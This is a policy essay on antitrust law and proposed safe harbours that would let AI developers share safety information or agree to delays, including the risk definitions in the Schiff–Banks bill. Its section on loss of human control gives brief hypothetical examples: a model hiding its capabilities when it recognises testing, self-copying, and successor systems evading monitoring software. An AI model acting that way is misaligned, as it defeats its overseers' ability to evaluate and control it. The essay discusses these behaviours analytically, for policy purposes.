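# Material risk thresholds in legal safe harbours for AI safety collaboration

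## What does a safe harbour for AI safety collaboration do, and why must it define a risk?

A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields conduct from liability if the conduct meets stated conditions. In AI policy, the phrase often refers to proposals that would let competing developers share safety information, test one another's models or agree to hold back a model without breaching antitrust law (the American name for competition law), which restricts agreements between competitors. The main text so far is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, or the Schiff–Banks bill. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it in the US Congress on 23 July 2026 with two members of the House. The bill would protect cooperation only against the dangers it lists, which range from weapons to the loss of human control over AI. A danger on such a list is called a covered risk.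 Ordinary antitrust law would still apply to cooperation against any other danger.

The term "safe harbour" is also used for a protection for outside researchers, who want assurance that a developer will not sue them or close their accounts for probing its models. It can also mean protection for developers against claims from people harmed by a model. An antitrust safe harbour does not affect those claims. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the AI rules proposed in November 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, would not affect them either.

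### What the competitors would do together

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven ways these companies could cooperate directly. They could test jointly, by designing evaluations together or attacking each other's models, so that one team catches what the other misses. They could share information about incidents and near misses, and exchange safety methods, such as techniques for making a model do what its developers intend or for measuring whether it does. They could also pool computing power for safety work, build models solely for safety tests, and write common technical standards. They could agree to pause development when a model reaches a certain level of danger.

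Some AI safety collaboration already happens. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's models, though only on models that the public could already use.

Safety cooperation can look much like a cartel. Members of a cartel also need to know what their rivals are about to sell and when, and an agreement to delay a dangerous model is, on its face, an agreement to sell less for a while. How close the resemblance is depends on what the companies discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a briefing for companies, treats threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques as safer subjects, and model capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier ones. A useful conversation about a dangerous model tends to stray from one group into the other, because it is hard to explain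 why a new model worries you without disclosing what it can do.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

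Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements as illegal without examining their effects, even if the parties had a good motive. Price fixing is the standard example. The rule usually also covers agreements to divide up a market and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make, develop or release less.

Other agreements are judged under the rule of reason, which means a court weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to competition. As the Supreme Court described it in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Courts decide most American antitrust cases this way, and would probably treat most joint testing the same way. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals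 Industry* explains that courts condemn a "naked" restraint outright, meaning one with no connection to a legitimate joint project, but give the fuller inquiry to a restraint that such a project reasonably needs. Two companies that test a model together and promise to keep the results confidential can point to such a project, but two companies that only promise each other to wait would find that much harder.

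Section 1 also requires an agreement. Felstead points out that a developer does not breach the section by pausing on its own, without any understanding with its rivals. The legal risk begins when the developer asks them for something in return.

Much of the fear comes from the number of parties who can sue. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share civil enforcement, and only the Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general can sue under federal law or their own. Private parties can also sue, and they bring most antitrust suits. A private party that wins collects treble damages, which are three times its proven loss, plus its legal fees. Even without trebling, private claims can far exceed a public penalty. In 2020 the European Commission fined a group of buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating the prices they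 paid. By the middle of 2026 sellers had reportedly claimed more than €10 billion in follow-on suits. Those are claims, not awards, and the case concerned prices, but a company's lawyers will have numbers of that size in mind when a researcher asks for permission to call a competitor.

### Why public safety is a weak defence

A developer sued over a safety agreement would naturally argue that the agreement kept people safe. The Supreme Court ruled on a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, which ruled out competitive bidding. When the government sued, the Society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and leave the public with dangerous structures.

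The Court refused to weigh that argument. It reasoned that Congress had already decided, by passing the Sherman Act, that competition benefits buyers in quality and safety as well as price, and that a defendant could not use the rule of reason to reopen that decision. The Court added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to a repeal of the statute. It said that an industry that thinks competition is harmful in its special circumstances should take the argument to Congress.

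The argument for a coordinated AI slowdown has the same structure as the engineers' argument: rivals who race will skimp on safety, so they should be allowed to agree not to race. Developers can still raise safety in court by arguing that joint testing gives customers a better and more trustworthy product, which counts as a benefit to competition. But they cannot easily argue that the product is safer because there is less competition, and defending an agreed delay requires a claim very close to that one.

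Antitrust specialists differ on how far the 1978 decision reaches. One contributor to *AI & Antitrust*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November 2026 survey of expert opinion, thought that it "arguably" bars agencies and courts from weighing other benefits against competitive harm, and feared that if safety could justify a restraint, other social and economic goals would soon follow. A court might still distinguish a short pause tied to a specific test result from a profession-wide ban on bidding. But current enforcers show little sympathy for worthy motives. According to Mayer Brown's *Proceed With Caution* (2026), the FTC holds that any collaboration between competitors that raises prices, narrows choice or cuts output threatens the harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, even when its purpose is environmental.

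### How much the law deters cooperation

In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic asked for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes similar appeals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for not cooperating more. It quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, risk-averse legal teams would not allow significant contact between ordinary employees of rival companies.

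The most specific evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 about distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs to copy its capabilities. He said that US models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped to cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. Members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and he said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns". This is better evidence than a general complaint because it identifies a specific conversation that members wanted but did not have. It is also consistent with an April 2026 Bloomberg report, which the International Center for Law & Economics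 (ICLE) cites in comments to the agencies. According to that report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information through the Forum to detect distillation but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Their concern had some basis. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division about that cooperation, he declined to address it directly but said that his team monitors the area.

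Other evidence is weaker. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. ICLE repeats the suggestion but cites Felstead for it, so it adds no independent evidence. A company also has commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model away from its closest competitor. Nearly all the testimony comes from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article, for example, was written by people who drafted their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill and supports the bill.

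Several current and former enforcers, by contrast, doubt that antitrust law is a large obstacle. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, also considers existing law sufficient. The current chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the large developers would use it to keep competitors out. Practising lawyers have made a milder version of the point. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

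That same month, Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official now in charge of antitrust, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, and that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports this alongside a statement from OpenAI's head of global policy that his company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If legal uncertainty were the main thing holding developers back, one would expect at least one of them to have asked the Department by then. A partial answer is that a formal opinion from either agency often takes months, and an informal meeting does not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

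Rivalry also deters cooperation, and no safe harbour will remove it. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal animosity limit what the leading companies will do together. Six other companies joined a forum under the same statute, so antitrust law hardly explains why SpaceXAI remains outside it.

The law probably does deter AI safety collaboration, but for different reasons in different cases. Technical exchanges about threats and flaws would mostly survive a lawsuit, but doubt about their legality leads to slow legal review, which stops them. Agreements to delay, however, are actually prohibited. A safe harbour would therefore mainly clarify the law on information sharing, but it would change the law on agreed delays.

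### The missing guidance

Companies could once consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies analysed joint ventures and when they would not normally object, mostly based on market share. They did not mention AI, but lawyers could cite them. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date, and did not replace them. FTC commissioners Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented, and Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

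On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and they later extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). Several research organisations, including RAND, asked for a passage on AI security. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, the attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries and wanted each arrangement judged on its facts. Their view matters because they can sue regardless of what the federal agencies decide.

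In September Woodward said that the administration was considering a narrower step, which was to update the agencies' existing guidance on sharing information about cyber threats to cover AI. In mid-November most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors were still hoping for guidance, and most also opposed a statutory exemption. The Justice Department published a nine-page memo on AI on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors will judge a company's compliance programme. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo creates no new legal obligations. It does not replace the 2000 guidelines, and nothing else seems to have done so by that date.

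New guidelines would help by telling companies what the two federal agencies intend to do. A judge in a private or state case might find them persuasive but could ignore them. Only legislation can bind every plaintiff, so developers have gone to Congress, where the Court said in 1978 that such arguments belong. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt in September to attach an exemption to a larger bill.

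### Why the definition of risk is the gate

A safe harbour changes the question a court asks about an agreement between companies. Under the rule of reason, the court asks how the agreement affected competition, whereas under the Schiff–Banks bill it would ask whether the companies acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing a covered risk. This would be an affirmative defence, which the companies would have to raise and prove. Good faith and exclusive purpose mean little as tests unless the statute defines the risk that the companies must be addressing. Almost any agreement between AI developers can be presented as a safety measure, so courts would have to rely largely on that definition, instead of the inquiry into competition, to separate acceptable agreements from unacceptable ones.

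Drafters can define the risk too narrowly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects competitors who exchange information about conventional cyber threats, but Just Security argues that it does not cover the present risks from AI. It would therefore give little assurance to developers who wanted to compare notes on models that deceive their testers. Researchers also often consult each other because they do not yet know how serious a finding is, and a definition that requires a demonstrated grave danger would protect them only after they had found out some other way. The harm from a narrow definition is hard to see because, as ICLE observes of legal uncertainty in general, it lies mostly in collaborations that never take place.

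A safe harbour that defines risk too broadly could protect a cartel that claims to act for safety. In one hypothetical case in Felstead, developers agree not to undercut each other on price so that everyone can afford to keep paying for safety research. This is price fixing under current law, but if a statute protected cooperation against any risk to safety, the developers could at least argue that they had complied with it. The largest companies could also declare unsafe any model that had not passed a test too expensive for a start-up to run, and then agree not to do business with anyone who sold such a model. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Critics see the present campaign for an exemption the same way, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley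 and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. An overly broad definition would harm customers and excluded competitors, and the safe harbour would weaken any lawsuit they brought in response.

Vague wording produces both errors. A cautious lawyer will read an unclear phrase narrowly and tell the researchers not to make the call, while a bolder one will read it broadly and approve the price floor. If in-house counsel cannot tell at the time whether a risk qualifies, the statute has only replaced uncertainty about what is "unreasonable" with uncertainty about what is a "risk".

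The Schiff–Banks bill would require internal controls on the use of shared information and notice to the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. Strict conditions like these can limit abuse of a broad definition of risk, but they don't help a company whose problem falls outside the definition.

The drafters must therefore decide which kinds of danger count and whether to set a materiality threshold, which a risk must reach before it counts. A threshold may set a minimum likelihood of harm (a probability test), a minimum seriousness (a severity test), or both. A statute that named "cyberattacks" and set no threshold would cover a defaced website as well as a regional blackout. If it covered only attacks likely to cause a blackout, the safe harbour would not protect two developers who had found a flaw but did not yet know what an attacker could do with it.

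## How have earlier safe harbours defined the danger they cover?

Congress had tied antitrust protection to a danger at least three times before anyone proposed doing so for AI. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about attacks on computer systems. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 protects agreements that the President has sought for national defence. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 offered protection to companies working together on vaccines, treatments and similar products. The Schiff–Banks bill borrows from the 2015 Act, but the two older models also matter because they can cover conduct that the 2015 Act does not protect.

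### The cybersecurity exemption began as guidance

On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. Some companies had kept quiet about attacks because their lawyers had warned them against talking to competitors. The agencies said they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing, as quoted in Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014). In 2000 the Justice Department had similarly signalled that it would not act against an Electric Power Research Institute plan to exchange real-time information about threats and attacks, according to Next TV's *DOJ: Cyberthreat Info Sharing Not Antitrust Violation*.

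Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement* explains that the agencies relied on the type of information being shared. Threat information is usually technical and narrow, which makes it very different from current or future prices, output or business plans. This reasoning had little to do with how dangerous an attack might be, so companies could discuss a trivial virus as freely as an attack on the power grid. The agencies did add that sharing had to be "properly designed", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014). They also warned that it must not be a cover for fixing prices or allocating markets, according to the National Law Review. This is presumably the guidance that Stanley Woodward was referring to in September 2026 when he talked of an update for AI.

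Venable pointed out at the time that the statement's main weakness was that it gave companies no protection from liability, a primary reason they had supported information-sharing bills. Congress provided that protection the following year.

### How likely and how serious a cyber threat must be

Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private entities do not violate antitrust law when they "exchange or provide a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. Its scope therefore depends on what these terms mean.

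Under the U.S. Code's current *Definitions* (2024), a "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through a computer system that "may result in an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system or its data. The harm can be weakened security, exposure, alteration or loss of use.

This probability threshold is very low. "May" requires only that an effort to do damage be possible, even if the effort might fail, so a phishing email that nobody has opened would meet it. The definition has no severity threshold. It does not include "substantially" before "adversely impact" or set a minimum number of victims or amount of loss, so an attempt on one employee's laptop counts in the same way as an attempt on a hospital network. The same list of definitions uses stricter wording for an "incident", which is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information.

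A "cyber threat indicator" is information "necessary to describe or identify" one of several things. They include:

- hostile probing of a system;
- a method of defeating a security control;
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident;
- a security vulnerability, even where the only sign of it is unusual activity.

A security vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". Two developers who find such a flaw could therefore discuss it before they know what an attacker could do with it.

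The definition of a threat limits the kind of harm covered but not its degree. It covers only harm to information systems and the information in them, so it would exclude a model that helped someone make a pathogen without compromising any computer. It also excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and any action that "solely involves a violation" of consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. This last exclusion could matter for distillation, because a rival that opens ordinary consumer accounts and puts a great many questions to a model may have violated only the terms of those accounts.

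In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body through which companies share threat intelligence, thought he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He also wanted Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks. A cautious in-house lawyer might not want to rely on that argument.

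### What keeps the cyber exemption narrow

The threshold is so low that almost any company can find a threat to discuss. The Act guards against cartels by limiting what companies may do once they have found one.

Under the exemption, companies may exchange threat indicators and defensive measures and help each other respond to threats. An indicator includes only information "necessary" to describe the threat, which excludes commercial detail that does not help to describe it. The exchange must also be intended to protect a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. A second paragraph of the exemption repeats this condition by limiting it to information or assistance given to help prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat or its effects.

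The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* also lists conduct that the Act never permits, including price fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotting, and exchanging price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The Act protects a developer that tells another how intruders tried to steal its model. But if the developer adds that it will now postpone its next release until March, it has probably disclosed its competitive planning, and the exemption does not cover that part of the conversation.

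The list does not name output restrictions, but naming them is hardly necessary. An agreement to release a model later is not an exchange of indicators, and a court would have to read "assistance" very broadly to include it.

Companies, not officials, decide whether a threat qualifies when they share the information, and they do not have to notify anyone. A court would consider the question only if somebody sued. The Act does require companies to secure what they receive and to remove personal information they know is unrelated to a threat. It also overrides state laws that restrict the activities it authorises, which is valuable because state attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases.

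This design suits a field in which warnings lose their value within hours. But because companies can share with each other without filing anything, there is no official register of protected exchanges, which makes the exemption's use hard to measure.

### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

At the start of December 2026, the Act was in force only under a temporary extension. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, the expiry date Congress originally set, and lawmakers have since revived it through short-term funding laws. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), from the small website Bureaucracy Times, counts two lapses. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Congress had still not settled its spending totals when Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion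 Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described the approaching deadline.

A longer renewal has support in both parties. Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep the extension. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee. He told Roll Call he would support a long-term renewal if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His objection does not concern the antitrust exemption or the definition of a threat.

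If the Act lapses again, companies will keep their protection for what they shared while it was in force, but not for new exchanges. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing since the permanent authority ended, although he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Temporary extensions covered much of that period, so his impression is not a good test of whether the exemption matters, but it fits the agencies' 2014 position that most of this sharing was lawful anyway.

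### Official findings under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 protects a wider range of conduct, but companies cannot start using it on their own judgment. Under the U.S. Code, the President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the President, must first find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to its preparedness programmes.

The section again uses "may" to express probability. "Direct" should exclude a danger that would reach the country only through a long chain of further events. The section sets no explicit level of harm, but a danger has to be fairly serious before anyone can call it a threat to national defence. That phrase covers more than the armed forces, since another paragraph provides for defence needs that arise from an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure".

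The President's finding only allows talks to begin. An official acting for the President must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching industry, and must have the Attorney General's approval. The official must also issue rules, after public notice, on how companies may develop agreements. The Attorney General and the FTC's chair, or their delegates, attend the meetings where companies develop these agreements. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript.

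An agreement takes effect only after two more written findings. The official who will administer it must certify that it is necessary for the national defence purpose. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must then find that the purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" by an agreement that harms competition less, or without any agreement. Both findings address whether the agreement is needed to respond to a danger the President has already identified, and neither requires an estimate of how likely that danger is or how much damage it would do.

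An agreement expires after five years unless the officials repeat their findings. Either official can end it sooner, and the companies lose protection for anything they do afterwards.

Even then, companies have only a defence. If someone sues, they must prove that they followed the rules and that the approved agreement covered what they did. The President or a designee must also have "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. The defence fails if the other side shows that the companies acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

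In return, the defence applies to civil and criminal cases under federal law and similar state laws. Unlike the 2015 Act, Section 708 has no list of forbidden conduct. Competitors could in principle agree on who will produce what, provided officials had approved the arrangement.

The government has used section 708 for some large tasks that it wanted done and organised itself. Shipping companies have standing agreements with the Maritime Administration to carry military cargo in a crisis, and in 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. A group of companies with its own concern cannot invoke the section unless it first persuades the executive branch to act.

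### Approval by product in the 2006 pandemic law

The pandemic provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Collaboration and coordination*, defines its scope by product and does not require anyone to find that a pandemic is likely. Companies can seek protection for work on a "security countermeasure", a "qualified countermeasure" or a "qualified pandemic or epidemic product". The FTC describes the beneficiaries as entities that create pandemic and biodefence drugs and vaccines. Covered activities include development, manufacture, distribution, purchase and storage.

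The definitions of those products, found elsewhere in federal health law, specify the danger. For instance, a security countermeasure must address a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as a material threat to the American population. This requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to an explicit materiality threshold. An official decides in advance whether an agent meets it, so the drug companies do not have to prove in an antitrust case that the threat is material.

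Approval has two stages. First, the Secretary of Health and Human Services holds a meeting or consultation, on the Secretary's own initiative or at the request of another official or an interested person. Antitrust officials may attend, the Secretary keeps a transcript, and the participants must stick to covered activities. Taking part in the meeting is not an antitrust violation, but the companies have no protection yet for any resulting agreement.

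They need a written agreement for that. The Secretary sends it to the Attorney General and the FTC's chair with an explanation of its purpose, its methods and why these particular companies must cooperate. The Attorney General has 15 business days to decide, and can take up to 10 more. The Attorney General may grant an exemption only if the conduct will not have "any substantial anticompetitive effect that is not reasonably necessary" for making the product available. An exemption lasts three years and is renewable.

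Companies may not agree on the price of a countermeasure, even with the Attorney General's approval. The exemption covers dividing a market or restricting production only if the Attorney General has expressly approved it. Under the 2015 Act, by contrast, nobody can approve the division of a market.

There is no well-known example of an exemption granted under this provision, even during COVID-19. Congress extended the provision six times, and the later extensions were mostly short. Under the codified text it expired after 31 March 2025, though a later funding law may have revived it, as happened with the 2015 Act.

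### Looser definitions, tighter conduct

| | 2015 cybersecurity Act | Defense Production Act, section 708 | 2006 pandemic provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Attacks on information systems and the information in them | Threats to national defence or its preparedness programmes | Pandemics and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents, through a list of products |
| Probability words | "may result in" an effort to cause harm | "may pose a direct threat" | None in the provision itself |
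| Severity words | None; any "adversely impact" is enough | None, beyond "national defense" | None in the provision itself; some product definitions require a material threat |
| Who decides, and when | The companies, when they share | The President or a delegate before talks; the administering official and the Attorney General before the agreement takes effect | The Attorney General, before the agreement takes effect |
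| Conduct that can qualify | Exchanging technical information and helping with the response | Whatever the approved agreement specifies | Development through to storage; limits on production only with express approval |
| Known use | No official count, since companies need not report exchanges | Military shipping; medical supplies in 2020 | No well-known exemption |

In these statutes, Congress let companies judge the danger themselves only where the protected conduct was narrow and mostly technical. Where competitors might need to do more, such as agreeing on production, officials had to approve the arrangement first. Congress did not limit this broader conduct to more likely dangers, since the probability test in section 708 is almost the same as the one in the 2015 Act.

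Three laws, written decades apart for different industries, are too few to show that Congress was deliberately following a sliding scale. Antitrust concessions also don't always depend on a danger, since the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research without requiring one.

Prior approval is also slow. Under the pandemic provision, the Attorney General has up to five weeks to decide after the companies have met and written an agreement, and approval under section 708 would normally take longer. A developer that has just discovered a way to steal its rivals' models could not wait that long to warn them.

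The two approval laws are also an awkward precedent for an AI pause because both were meant mainly to increase production, while an agreement to delay a model has the opposite aim. The heading of section 708 refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and the pandemic provision requires that an agreement help to make a product available. None of the three laws lets competitors agree to such a delay on their own assessment of the danger. Drafters can cite the 2015 Act in support of a very low threshold for technical exchanges, but they will need another justification for applying that threshold to agreed delays.

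## Which kinds of AI risk would be protected?

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (the Schiff–Banks bill) would apply the same list of dangers to everything it protects, from a phone call between two researchers to an agreed delay. As introduced, the bill defines a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" as the potential for AI to do at least one of six things. The definition covers every stage from development to release and use, so developers could discuss a model before releasing it. The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2019 defence law that sets no minimum size or capability, so a small specialised model can also pose a covered risk.

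### Four dangers that count on their own

The first risk on the list is AI that a "covered nation" might steal, distil, weaponise, train, develop or deploy in a way that significantly threatens national security. Just Security explains that the covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Suppose two American developers each notice thousands of new accounts putting similar questions to their models, apparently for a Chinese state laboratory that wants to copy the models' coding ability. The developers could compare where the accounts connect from, how they behave, and their hashed prompts, which are scrambled so that the developers can check whether two questions match without seeing the questions. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has recommended sharing all three kinds of information, according to Just Security.

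The category can cover a model that a covered nation trained itself, without copying American technology. But the actor must be the nation or an entity it owns, controls or directs. Many Chinese AI developers are private companies, so American companies would need some evidence of state control or direction before relying on this category.

The bill also covers AI that could substantially help anyone make or use an offensive cyber weapon, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one. For example, a developer might find in testing that its model can guide a biology student through growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer could then ask its competitors whether their models do the same and how they stopped it. The list does not include conventional weapons, so similar help with explosives would not count. The bill does not define "offensive cyber weapon", although attackers and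 defenders often use the same software. A program that finds unknown flaws in a web browser might be a weapon or a repair tool, depending on who runs it.

The third danger is AI that disrupts or damages critical infrastructure, or takes it out of its operators' control, if a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety is reasonably likely. For example, if an electricity company lets an AI agent balance its grid, and the agent's developer finds that it sometimes shuts down substations when its sensors disagree, the developer could warn others who sell similar agents. The 2015 cybersecurity Act would not help here because, unlike the bill, it requires an unauthorised effort to harm a system and so excludes accidents. The bill's wording closely follows the standard 2001 federal definition of critical infrastructure but omits "national economic security", so a failure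 that froze card payments for a day without endangering anyone would be harder to bring under the bill.

The fourth is a loss of human control. It covers AI that could substantially reduce the ability of its developer, operator, user, auditor or government overseer to monitor, evaluate, contain or shut it down. For example, a model might recognise when its developer is testing it and hide what it can do, making the test results unreliable. Felstead lists other behaviour that would probably qualify, including models that copy themselves without permission and models whose written reasoning becomes too opaque to follow. Under the bill, the reduced ability to oversee the AI counts as harm even if no one is injured and nothing is stolen.

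That makes the category unusually wide, and closed developers, which lose customers to free models, might try to use it against open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot switch off the copies that other people download. A group of competitors could argue that releasing the weights therefore reduces the developer's ability to restrict or terminate the AI. The definition probably requires the AI's own behaviour to reduce human control, because it refers to the potential "for artificial intelligence" to do so, not to a company's decision to publish. But it also mentions risks that arise during release, so a court could decide otherwise.

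### Two dangers that depend on the others

The fifth category covers AI that improves AI without human direction, but only if the improvement creates a substantial risk of one of the four dangers above. Suppose a developer lets a system design, train and test its own successors, and each successor is better at evading the monitoring software. The developer could consult its rivals about that, because the improvement threatens human control. Rapid improvement at mathematics would not be enough on its own for this category to apply.

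Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and they compete on how well they do it. Without the condition, competitors could agree to limit automated research and claim protection by citing faster improvement alone, without identifying any harm the research might cause. The drawback is that researchers may see faster improvement well before they can say what it will lead to. In practice, they could often rely on the control category, since a system that changes faster than its evaluators can test it already reduces their ability to evaluate it.

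The last category is vulnerability to unauthorised access, which the bill defines broadly to include copying a model's weights, planting a backdoor or false training data, and systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct" a model's capabilities. The sponsors avoid a problem with the 2015 Act by naming distillation expressly, since that Act excludes conduct that violates only consumer terms of service.

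A vulnerability can qualify in either of two ways. One is that the access it allows creates a substantial risk of a danger in the other five categories. For example, a flaw in a cloud storage system might let a criminal gang copy a model that can help design a pathogen, a danger in the weapons category. Since autonomous improvement must itself lead to one of the first four dangers, any vulnerability that relies on it must eventually do so too.

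Under the other, the access need only be "for the benefit of" a covered nation or an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs, or take place under the direction or control of either. No further danger is required. This partly undercuts the first category, which requires the theft or distillation to pose a significant threat to national security. Two developers worried about Chinese agents copying an unremarkable customer service model could avoid that requirement by describing the problem as a vulnerability. They might also find it easier to show that a private Chinese company's copying would benefit the Chinese state than that the state controls the company.

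If an American start-up distils a rival's model, its querying is unauthorised access under the definition, but the established developers could cooperate against it only if the copying created one of the other listed dangers. They could argue that it did, because distillation does not reliably preserve a model's safeguards, as Just Security points out in discussing Chinese copies. A court would have to decide whether the missing safeguards substantially increased the risk of a weapon or another listed danger, or whether the developers were mainly objecting to a cheaper competitor.

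### From the Law Reform Institute's draft to the bill

The Law Reform Institute produced an earlier, related draft, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, dated 30 May 2025. Felstead quotes its main clause, which would have let companies exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk. The clause's scope depended on how the draft defined "frontier model risk", but no public copy of that definition has been found. The Institute might have started with the same six categories, a shorter list or a general description.

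The bill's long title retains the phrase "artificial intelligence frontier model risks", but its provisions never use the word "frontier" and apply to AI of any kind. The bill also protects agreements to delay or limit AI, which the draft clause does not mention. It adds identification, evaluation, testing and analysis to the list of acceptable purposes, which helps researchers who have only begun to look into a problem and have nothing yet to mitigate.

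Another change makes the definition of risk matter more in the Schiff–Banks bill than in the 2025 draft, which would have let antitrust agencies correct for a loose definition afterwards. The Institute proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop any anticompetitive conduct that would have been illegal without the exemption. Companies would have escaped damages, but the agencies could have ended a harmful arrangement whatever danger it addressed. Under the bill, once companies have proved their defence, only the Attorney General can ask a court to stop their cooperation, and must show that it is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall, not just that it harms competition.

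Felstead's own account of "catastrophic risk", published in November 2025, is similar to the bill's list. He includes help with weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, AI that enables more dangerous AI, and unauthorised access by states and others. He does not list critical infrastructure separately, and he puts job losses, biased government decisions and mass surveillance under other headings. The similarity suggests that the sponsors mostly adopted a grouping that people in AI safety already used, though his list is not evidence of what the Institute wrote.

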